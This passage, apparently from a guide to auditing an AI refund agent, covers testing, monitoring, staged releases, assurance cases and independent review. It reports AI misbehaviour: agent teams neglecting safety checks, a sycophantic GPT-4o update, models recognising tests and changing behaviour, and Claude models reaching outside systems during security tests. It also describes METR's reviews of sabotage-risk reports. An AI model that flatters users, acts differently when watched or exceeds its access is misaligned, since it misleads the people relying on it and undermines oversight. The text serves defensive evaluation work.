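The retailer might also replace its single agent with a team in which one agent reads requests, another decides and a third pays. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that such teams can behave less safely than one agent running on the same model. In their main test, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per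 patient. No program could meet both targets with the data provided, so the agents had to choose a balance between them.

Each team had a manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than that of programs built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for two weaker ones. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A team's results on one task therefore do not reliably predict its results on another.

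The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it missed sick patients, and to fix it once they knew. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap in the sepsis task, but much less in the news task. An AI model identified the behaviours from transcripts, so the percentage depends partly on how accurately it did so.

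Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies:

| Change to the team | Result on the two programming tasks |
|---|---|
| Shared group chat | Some improvement on the sepsis task with two models, otherwise unreliable |
| Agents review one another's work, with or without a focus on safety | Unreliable |
| A written safety specification for the whole system | Small and inconsistent improvement |
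| One agent with responsibility for safety and authority to change any file | Often worked, but not with every model |
| The safety agent and the written specification together | Most reliable |

The combination restored roughly single-agent behaviour in almost every case, though with one model it closed only part of the gap on the news task. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for safety did not reliably close the gap, perhaps because no particular programmer was left to do the work. The researchers tested only Claude models, on tasks that forced a choice between safety and another goal, so a retailer using different models would need to run its own test.

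To test a team of refund agents, the auditors could plant a fault that no single step reveals. The look-up agent passes on $240 as "amount", the deciding agent approves a refund for one item, and the paying agent receives an approved sum. The auditors record whether any agent compares the payment with the item, and whether an agent that detects the mismatch stops the payment or only mentions the problem. They then repeat the test with one agent responsible for the whole refund and able to hold any payment.

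### Comparing AI judges with experts

Many companies use an AI judge, a model that grades another model's work, because people can't read everything. Kim and colleagues found that judges give too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. Judges also give too little credit to more accurate models. The researchers therefore recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known correct answers. A retailer that changes its agent's model has to repeat the check even if the judge stays the same.

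Two experienced clerks can create the answer key by labeling 100 wrong refunds and 300 right ones without seeing the judge's verdicts. If only one refund in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 400 would probably contain no wrong refunds, which would make it nearly useless for measuring misses. If the judge misses 10 of the 100 wrong refunds and raises a false alarm on 6 of the 300 right ones, the auditors should report a miss rate of 10 percent and a false alarm rate of 2 percent. A single accuracy score would be misleading, because a judge that approved every refund would be 99.9 percent accurate when only one in 1,000 is wrong.

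At 2,000 requests a day, with two wrong payments among them, the judge would raise about 42 alarms, 40 of them false. The test included only 300 right refunds, so the true number of false alarms could be from about 18 to 86 a day. The retailer can't use such a judge to tell whether wrong payments are within the limit of two a day, because a small error in the estimated false alarm rate would change the expected number of alarms by much more than two.

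If the judge also reads reports from other software, the auditors should test whether it trusts those reports too much. *Trusting the Tool* raises this question about AI models that search for security flaws using other tools. In the refund process, the auditors could attach a false note saying that the payment tool has verified the amount, and see whether the judge then passes mistakes it caught before.

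### Finding out whether anyone acts on an alarm

False alarms make staff less likely to respond to real ones. If 20 of every 21 alarms are false, staff may start closing them unread. Auditors can check how many alarms staff close within a few seconds, and plant a real problem among the false alarms to see whether anyone investigates.

They should also test the whole response outside working hours. Suppose they feed a burst of faulty test refunds into a copy of the process connected to the real alarm system at 3 a.m. on a Saturday. They record when the alarm goes off, when a person reads it and when somebody stops payments on the copy. The alarm might go off within four minutes, but if it sends an e-mail to a shared mailbox that nobody opens until 9 a.m. on Monday, nobody reads it for 54 hours. The faulty price field caused 15 extra wrong payments a day, so in that time it would have caused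 about 34, more than half of the month's error budget.

The delay may continue after someone reads the message, because the person on duty might not have permission to stop payments, or might hesitate to do so without calling a manager who is asleep. The retailer can authorize the duty staff in writing to stop payments, and the auditors can repeat the drill unannounced on another night.

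## Checking live traffic and testing again after changes

Every test so far, including the alarm drill, shows only how the refund process worked on the day of the test. A month later, the supplier may have replaced the model, someone in the support team may have added a line to the prompt, and the payment company may have changed how long it waits before timing out. Customers also return more gifts after Christmas, and more empty boxes once the trick has spread on a forum. An audit therefore needs an expiry date and a list of changes that make it expire sooner. Between audits, the retailer has to test each new version before it handles all the refunds, and count failures in live traffic to catch changes that nobody announced.

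### Moving to a new version in stages

Suppose the retailer wants to switch to a newer model. The cheapest first step is to replay recorded cases. The auditors take 3,000 of last month's requests, run them through the new version on the test copy, and compare its decisions with the old ones. At 8 cents a run, this costs $240. The auditors need each order record as it stood when the request arrived, because today's records already show the refund. If the decisions differ on 60 requests, clerks need to work out the right answer for only those 60. This comparison misses any request that both versions get wrong in the same way.

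OpenAI uses a similar method called Deployment Simulation. It takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. After release, it repeats the measurement on real traffic to check the forecast. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) applies this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. The researchers made their predictions for one release, GPT-5.4, before they saw the outcome. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 percent of the time. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54 percent of the time, little better than chance.

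A replay can test only one reply at a time, because the customer's next recorded message was a response to what the old agent said. The replay should also include past incidents, such as the changed price field. OpenAI did something similar after pausing internal use of a model built for long tasks. It turned the failures it had observed into tests and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in deployment.

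Next, the new version runs in shadow. It receives each live request at the same time as the old version, but only the old version's actions take effect. This can reveal problems that recorded cases don't show, such as slow replies at busy times. The retailer has to block all of the shadow version's actions, including its referrals, or the reviewers will get every large refund twice. A week of shadow running costs about $1,120 and covers weekdays and a weekend. It doesn't show how customers respond to the new version's letters, since nobody receives them.

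The retailer then gives the new version a small share of real requests, which engineers call a canary release. With 5 percent of traffic, the new version handles 700 requests in a week. If it makes one wrong payment per 1,000 requests, the most the retailer allows, the expected number is 0.7. A version ten times worse would make about seven, which somebody should notice, but one twice as bad would make about 1.4 and probably pass. A canary release therefore protects against large faults, and the retailer should raise the share in steps and keep counting wrong payments. The software should assign each customer to one version, so that someone who writes twice doesn't deal with both.

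If the new version does badly, the retailer rolls back to the old one. It has to keep the old model, prompt and tool settings together, because the old prompt may be untested with a new payment tool. It also has to check how long the supplier will keep the old model available. Rolling back doesn't recover money already sent, so someone must go through the requests the new version handled. The auditors should rehearse the rollback and time it, since about 83 more requests arrive every hour.

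### An alarm for wrong payments

A control chart is a graph of a regular count, such as wrong payments per day, with a line that marks an unusually high value. Suppose the refund process makes two wrong payments a day on average, and they happen independently. The chance of a count k on a given day is then:

P(k) = e⁻² × 2ᵏ ÷ k!

The chances of seven or more add up to 0.45 percent, so an alarm set at seven sounds falsely about once in 220 days. If the true average triples to six a day, the chance of reaching seven rises to 39 percent, and the alarm takes an average of about 2.5 days to sound. The changed price field, which caused 15 extra wrong payments a day, would almost certainly have set off the alarm on the first day.

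Those figures assume that someone sees every wrong payment. If clerks check a random 100 of the 2,000 cases a day, they should expect to find only 0.1 wrong payments. An alarm at seven would be useless, so the retailer would have to set it at two to get a similar rate of false alarms:

| Cases checked each day | Expected wrong payments found | Alarm at | False alarm, on average | Time to catch a tripling, on average |
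|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 | 7 | Every 220 days | 2.5 days |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2 | Every 210 days | 27 days |

In 27 days, the process would make about 160 wrong payments, which is more than the error budget for two and a half months. The retailer can do much better by having a program compare every payment with the customer's receipt. Clerks can then use their 100 checks to look for mistakes that the program can't detect, such as refunds to the wrong person.

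Small changes take longer to show up. The daily alarm takes about 30 days to catch a rise from two wrong payments a day to three. A second alarm, set to sound at 22 wrong payments in a week, catches it in about 16 days and sounds falsely about every 240 days. The limits also have to change with the number of requests. If requests double after Christmas and the failure rate stays the same, the daily alarm will sound falsely about every nine days.

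Searching the logs can also miss failures. After Claude models gained access to outside companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A simple first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases as serious. Before the retailer trusts a low count, it should check that its logs cover every request, for example by comparing the number of logged payments with the bank's count.

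### Three faults in the service behind Claude

A retailer that tests every change it makes can still be caught out by its supplier. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes how three faults made Claude's answers worse while the models themselves stayed the same:

| Fault | Start, and first fix or rollback | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August to 4 September | Worse answers |
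| Wrong settings on one group of servers | 25 August to 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English questions; obvious errors in code |
| A bug in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips | Late August to 4 September | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out |

The first fault initially affected 0.8 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests. Some customers were affected much more than others, because those whose requests reached a wrong server were likely to be sent there again.

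The third bug had been hidden for months by a workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem. In August they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause of that problem, and exposed the deeper bug. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were enabled.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual ones and didn't start investigating until late in the month. Its benchmarks, spot checks and canary releases had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers also had no clear way to connect complaints with particular changes. The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests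 continuously on the live systems.

None of this would have appeared in a customer's record of changes. If the first fault had reached 0.8 percent of refund requests, or 16 a day, and a quarter of those had ended in a wrong payment, wrong payments would have tripled from two a day to six. The daily alarm would catch an increase of that size in 2.5 days. The retailer could also send the same 200 test requests through the live model service every night, for $16. Each request should start a new session, since a single long session might keep reaching a healthy server.

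### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's tests missed a different problem in April 2025, when an update made its model GPT-4o too eager to please. Besides praising people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery.

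The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. OpenAI relied on the favourable results and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the model's instructions that night to limit the harm, and on Monday they began a rollback that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

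A larger trial might not have helped. People often like being flattered, so a trial that measured their approval would favour the faulty version however many took part. Similarly, if the retailer judged a new refund agent by customer satisfaction, one that overpaid would score very well. The retailer has to count both overpayments and underpayments during the canary release, and the final test has to cover all the changes together.

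OpenAI now says it will block a release over problems with behaviour, even if it can't measure them precisely and the trial results look good. It has also added tests for flattery, plans an early trial for volunteers in some cases, and promises to explain known limitations even for small updates. The retailer could similarly let its reviewers delay a release. If an experienced reviewer says the new agent's decisions look odd, the release would wait until someone has read a sample of them.

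### Three small changes to Claude Code

Anthropic published another account in April 2026, after what Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* calls weeks of user backlash. This time the faults were in its programming agent, Claude Code, and in other products built on the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three deliberate changes.

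On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results, but users disliked the trade-off, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. On 26 March, it changed the software to clear an agent's old reasoning once if a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared it again on every later turn, and the agent became forgetful. On 16 April, the company added a line to the prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop on one measure, and the company removed the line on 20 April.

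The bug in the second change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped hide it. Test requests for the refund process could miss a similar bug if they all run from start to finish in a minute. The auditors should include some requests where the customer answers the agent's question a day later.

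The prompt change shows why test size matters. If an agent gets 90 percent of a difficult set right, auditors need to test each version on about 1,800 requests to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 87 percent. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's prompt and removes lines one at a time to measure each line's effect. It also promises to release changes that might make the agent less capable gradually, with a waiting period at each stage.

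Both of Anthropic's investigations started slowly because complaints looked like normal variation. The retailer can reduce that delay by recording the model, prompt and tool versions with every request and marking each change on the control chart. When complaints rise, staff can compare customers who had the new version with those who didn't.

### NIST's survey of monitoring

These companies had large engineering teams, and the advice available to a smaller one is thin. In their March 2026 report for NIST, AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They sorted what practitioners and researchers had written or said about monitoring into six categories. The refund process might use them like this:

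| Category | Question | Possible measure for refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong payments per 1,000 requests |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Time-outs; minutes per request |
| Human factors | Is it clear to people, and of good quality? | Planted mistakes that reviewers miss |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Refund claims per account; blocked payments |
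| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Letters that omit a customer's legal rights |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Wrongly refused refunds, by group of customers |

The most basic gap is a lack of trusted standards for what to monitor and how. Companies also share little about incidents, and the people who run a system often can't see inside the model or learn how a supplier has changed it. The correct answers needed to check live results may arrive late or never. Logs are scattered across systems, and pop-up surveys tend to attract only unhappy customers. How people interact with AI came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected it.

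The report documents these problems but doesn't test solutions or measure which gaps do the most harm. Its literature review ended in June 2025, before either of Anthropic's accounts appeared. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", but the report doesn't settle how often to monitor or what should trigger a new evaluation.

### Which changes should trigger which tests

The retailer therefore has to write its own rule. It could repeat the whole audit after every change, but staff would soon stop reporting small ones. A better rule matches the tests to what the change could affect:

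| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Replay, rewordings and repeated runs; tool faults; attacks; then shadow and canary release. Measure reviewers' miss rate again afterwards |
| Any change to the prompt, even one line | Full replay and the recorded attacks; then canary release |
| New tool, or a change in what a data field means | Faults in that tool; replay with the new data; lost confirmations |
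| Wider permissions | Update the map and failure analysis; attack the new permission |
| New country, product or kind of return | Fresh cases of that kind, enough to support the limit |
| More referrals, or fewer reviewers | Overload test and planted mistakes |
| Alarm, incident or unexplained complaints | The nightly requests; replay of recent failures; search for unannounced changes |
| No known change for six months | A new random sample, a restored backup and a fresh look at the map |

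The six-month interval is a judgment, and a process that could do more harm should have a shorter one. Urgent repairs also need a faster procedure. If the agent is overpaying now, the retailer can stop payments, apply the repair, replay 200 cases and restart with a small share of traffic, then run the full tests over the next few days.

The rule depends on people reporting their changes, but the database team that altered the price field had no reason to think of the refund agent. The map lists who owns each tool and data source, so the auditors can ask each owner to notify them of changes. They can then check the notices they receive against the database's own record of changes.

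### When a model suspects a test

Repeating the tests may not help if the model behaves differently during them. Test awareness, which researchers usually call evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Rao and colleagues note that some models have recognised evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports more broadly that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

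Suppose the refund agent handled 3,000 test requests without a wrong payment but suspected it was being tested in 95 percent of them. If it was careful only because of that suspicion, the other 150 requests are the only evidence of its normal behaviour, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2 percent on its failure rate instead of 0.1 percent. This is the worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it or act the same way regardless. Ordinary refund requests also probably arouse less suspicion than an invented safety scenario.

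Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it is aware of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened this awareness. Behaviour on safety questions changed, but the size and even the direction of the change differed between models, and other studies found smaller effects. Models often behave more safely when their output identifies the situation as a test, which would make test results too favourable.

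*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for effects of test awareness on its behaviour. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and an AI judge scored what they found. The judge connected awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made in 43 percent of the audit transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse. The objection is fair, because readers can't correct the test results for this effect using the 43 percent figure alone.

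An auditor can at least compare tests with real work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts how often the model Beam mentions being in a test, in safety tests and in live traffic. The rates were similar, except in tests of attempts to get round its restrictions. This is reassuring, but the report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the surroundings. If real tasks look equally odd to the model, it will be just as suspicious in use, and the test still represents normal behaviour. The auditors of the refund process should therefore use real requests and remove giveaways from the copy, such as a database called "test" or 500 customers who all joined on the same day.

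### What real traffic adds, and its cost to privacy

Replayed conversations partly solve the problem. In OpenAI's study, they scored much closer to real traffic than traditional tests did on measures of test awareness. But a replay still needs a simulated payment tool, which an agent might notice. Checking a sample of completed refunds avoids this problem because the agent was doing real work. If the failure rate in live traffic is three times the rate in tests of the same kinds of request, the auditors should distrust the tests, whether the cause is test awareness or unrealistic cases.

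However, live traffic is unreliable for finding rare disasters. It may not include an attack that would make the agent leak the customer file, and if it does, the auditors learn of the weakness only after the harm. They still need to run attacks on a copy. Those are probably the easiest tests for a model to detect, which is one more reason to restrict the mail login.

Reading real requests also exposes customers' names, addresses, bank details and sometimes their reasons for returning a medical product. OpenAI used conversations only from people who had allowed it to use their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying information before the tests. It also excluded conversations with attached files, for technical reasons. Its researchers say the results best represent the remaining traffic. A retailer that excluded attachments would leave photographs of damaged goods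 out of its tests, along with any instructions hidden in the files.

Stricter privacy can also slow repairs. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't reported, which made the faults of 2025 harder to reproduce. Outside auditors may get no access. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines public conversations as a substitute, but a public collection is unlikely to include refund requests with their order records.

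A program can do most of the checking by comparing payments with receipts inside the retailer's existing system, without anyone reading a message. For the 100 cases that clerks read, the retailer can hide bank details, record who opened each case and delete the copies after 30 days. For replays, it should swap real names and account numbers for realistic invented ones, using the same replacement throughout a case. This protects customers as well as blanking out the details would, but still lets auditors check whether the money went to the right person. It also avoids requests from "[NAME REMOVED]", which would reveal the test to the agent.

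## Reaching a verdict that others can check

Tests and monitoring give the auditors results, but someone still has to decide whether the refund process may carry on. There are four possible verdicts:

| Verdict | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The evidence supports every limit, for a stated version and period | Wrong payments are well within the limit, and no severe weakness is open |
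| Accept with conditions | A gap remains, and a named person can cover it by a set date | Reviewers only just catch enough mistakes, so the retailer keeps planting them |
| Restrict | A limit fails for work that the retailer can separate from the rest | The agent stops paying refunds on part of an order |
| Stop | A severe or catastrophic limit fails, and no restriction would prevent the harm | A hidden instruction can make the agent leak the customer file |

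The auditors should write down which results lead to which verdict before they test, for the same reason that they fix the number of runs. Missing evidence counts against the process. If the auditors had time for only 300 runs, they can't conclude that the process meets a limit of one wrong payment in 1,000, even if every run was clean.

The auditors decide the verdict, but the manager responsible for refunds decides what to do about it. A manager who keeps the process running after a "stop" verdict should have to put that decision and the reasons for it in writing.

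### An assurance case for refunds

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Suppose the retailer has repaired the weaknesses found so far. The payment tool now enforces the $500 limit and compares each refund with the customer's receipt, and the mail login opens one customer's record at a time. The main claim is that for the next six months, with the current model, prompt and tools and up to 2,000 requests a day, the process will stay within the retailer's limits. Part of the case might look like this:

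| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 request in 1,000 ends in a wrong payment | 9 failures in 19,400 random requests | Customers keep sending the same mix of requests | 7 of the 9 were partial returns, which rise after Christmas |
| A wrong price in the order record can't cause a wrong payment | The payment tool stopped all 200 wrong prices that the auditors injected | The receipt doesn't depend on the order record | Some older orders may have no receipt |
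| At most 1 large refund in 1,000 is wrong | The agent misjudges 0.5 percent for reasons other than price; reviewers missed 12 of 60 such mistakes | Reviewers do as well on real mistakes as on planted ones | People miss more when mistakes are rare |
| No letter contains another customer's data | A check of the mail login's code | Each account number belongs to one customer | A support worker remembers two customers with the same number |

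The first sub-claim passes, because nine failures in 19,400 requests put the failure rate below about 0.8 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. But partial returns failed at a rate of 1.8 in 1,000, compared with 0.13 in 1,000 for all other requests. If partial returns grow from a fifth of requests to half, the expected overall rate rises to 0.97 in 1,000, which leaves no margin.

If reviewers miss 20 percent of mistakes, as measured, the error rate for large refunds is exactly at its limit. But the test used only 60 planted mistakes, so the true miss rate could be as high as 32 percent, in which case 0.16 percent of large refunds would be wrong.

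A reasonable verdict is to accept with conditions. The retailer must search for duplicate account numbers before the verdict takes effect, plant one mistake a day in the review queue, and retest partial returns before Christmas.

The auditors hand over the requests, the answer key, the scoring program and every version number so that someone else can check their work without having to trust them. A second auditor can regrade a random sample instead of repeating all 19,400 runs. If the first team had wrongly marked 1 percent of the runs as correct, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one such mistake 95 percent of the time.

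### One unsupported assumption

Suppose the second auditor asks an engineer where the receipts come from and learns that the retailer's software generates each one from the order database whenever someone opens it. Everyone had assumed that the retailer stored a copy of each receipt at the time of sale.

The injection test was sound but limited. The auditors had changed the price only in the database's reply to the agent. The database and the receipt still showed $80, so the payment tool stopped the refund. If the database team changes the price field again, the receipt and the order record will both show $240, and the tool will pay. Wrong payments will then exceed the limit, as they did last time.

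The test results have not changed, but the verdict now has to be "restrict". The agent can keep refunding whole orders, because the order total is the right amount to refund. Partial returns, about 400 a day, have to wait until the retailer saves its receipts at the time of sale. The database team made the last change to the price field without thinking of refunds, so a promise to leave the field alone in the meantime may not hold, though a more lenient auditor might accept it.

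The auditors should therefore ask whether each assumption, if false, would change the verdict. If it would, the assumption needs evidence of its own. Here, they could have got that evidence by asking an engineer one question, or by running a test that changed the price in a copy of the database instead of in the reply.

### Arguing for what one already wants

The main criticism of assurance cases is that they encourage people to argue for a conclusion they already hold. In a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation, Leveson argued that people asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook other evidence.

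The standard example is a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the Nimrod only a year or two before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, and that they had left many hazards open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases".

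Defenders reply that reviewers should be told to look for defects. The retailer asks the reviewer for the three most likely ways in which the case is wrong, rather than whether it is convincing. That seems right, and the column for counter-evidence serves the same purpose, but neither helps if the reviewer is bad at finding flaws. The auditors can test this by giving the reviewer a copy of the case with a known flaw in it, such as the mistake about receipts, and seeing whether the reviewer notices. A reviewer told to find defects will also find trivial ones, so for each objection the reviewer should state which sub-claim would fail and how that would affect the verdict.

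### What the auditor needs to see

An auditor can't find such flaws from a summary. For the refund process, the auditor needs:

- **Logs** of every request, including each call to a tool, and the bank's records to compare them with.
- **Versions** of the model, prompt, tools and refund rules, with the date of each change.
- **Test access**, meaning a copy of the process and permission to break it.
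- **Interviews** with the people who do the work, without their managers in the room. Both the redrawn receipts and the duplicate account number came from conversations.
- **Unreported incidents**, including near misses and complaints that somebody closed without investigating.

The last item is the hardest to get, because the company may not know about the incidents. In August 2026, while gathering records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, Anthropic staff found the transcripts that the company's first search had missed. Asking a company for complete records can uncover incidents it had missed, even before the auditor reads them.

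METR's access to Anthropic has varied considerably. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided internal documents, written answers, interviews with key employees and the full text of the report. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), in March, METR saw five passages withheld from the public and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The review it published in October was based on much less.

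### METR's October 2026 review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an assurance case that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. The case has eight claims, some with sub-claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and the seventh is that the company has considered the right threats. The report then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

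Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

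Rejecting the case for a conclusion matters even when the reviewer agrees with the conclusion, because the reason for a verdict determines how long it stays valid. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, the verdict expires when a more capable model arrives. If the verdict had rested on safeguards that METR trusted, it might have carried over to the next model. Similarly, if an auditor accepted the refund agent because it handles only small sums, that verdict would lapse when the retailer raised the $500 limit.

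In the October review, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have been too confident in the monitoring, and outsiders still can't inspect the examples.

Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. Every audit report could usefully open with a similar statement of the review's limits and the company's control over publication.

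METR (2026) provided a precedent in May when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic's report, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. One defect was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see what the company's planned corrections had changed.

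### More access for the auditor, less evidence for the public

The terms changed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that a METR team now has access much like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

The company can still redact evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, state that they depended on redacted material, and list in a table which evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders therefore had less evidence with which to check the auditors' conclusions, even though the auditors had seen more than ever.

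Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a case that shows how much such gaps matter. In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

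The retailer also has secrets, mainly the rules it uses to spot fraud. It can let a second auditor read them under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the limits, the number of test runs and the failures. A customer could then check whether the verdict follows from the results, but not whether the results are true.

### When the audited firm pays

There is good experimental evidence that auditors are more lenient when the audited firm chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random to a random half of 473 factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid the auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the usual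 system reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Those under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The changes happened together, so nobody can isolate the effect of the fixed fee. But most of the changes would suit refund audits. A trade association or an insurer could pick the auditor and pay a flat fee in advance, and a second firm could regrade a sample of the runs.

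Anthropic's conditions for evaluators include holding no equity in the company, but evaluators can also have ties that aren't financial. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify many accountants from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted.

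The last point is hard to answer while access depends on the company's goodwill. METR's record doesn't show whether it is biased. In May, October and November it criticised Anthropic's reasoning or evidence but agreed that the risk was low. An honest reviewer would do that if the risk was low, but a reviewer friendly to Anthropic might do the same. A reviewer without those ties could help settle whether METR is biased by examining the same private evidence.

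### What regulated industries require

Refunds are lightly regulated, but other industries have had to decide who checks a system, what evidence counts and what happens after a change:

| Field and rules | Who checks | What evidence counts | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software: DO-178C | The regulator, or specialists it authorises, some of them the manufacturer's employees | Requirements traced to code and tests, with stricter tests where failure would do more harm | The manufacturer works out what the change affects and repeats that work |
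| Driverless vehicles: UL 4600 | The company and an independent assessor | A safety case, with measurements from the road tied to its claims | The company updates the case and checks which claims still hold |
| US bank models: SR 26-2 | The bank, under federal supervision | Validation and monitoring in proportion to risk | The bank decides, according to risk |
| UK bank models: SS1/23 | Validators independent of the developers; a senior manager is accountable | An inventory of models, validation and monitoring | Validators look again at material changes |
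| Medical devices: FDA | The US regulator, before sale, for most devices that carry real risk | Performance tests and, where needed, clinical data | A new application if the change could significantly affect safety, unless an approved plan covers it |
| High-risk AI: EU AI Act | Usually the provider; an outside body in some cases; national authorities supervise | Technical documents, risk management, records | A new assessment after a substantial modification |

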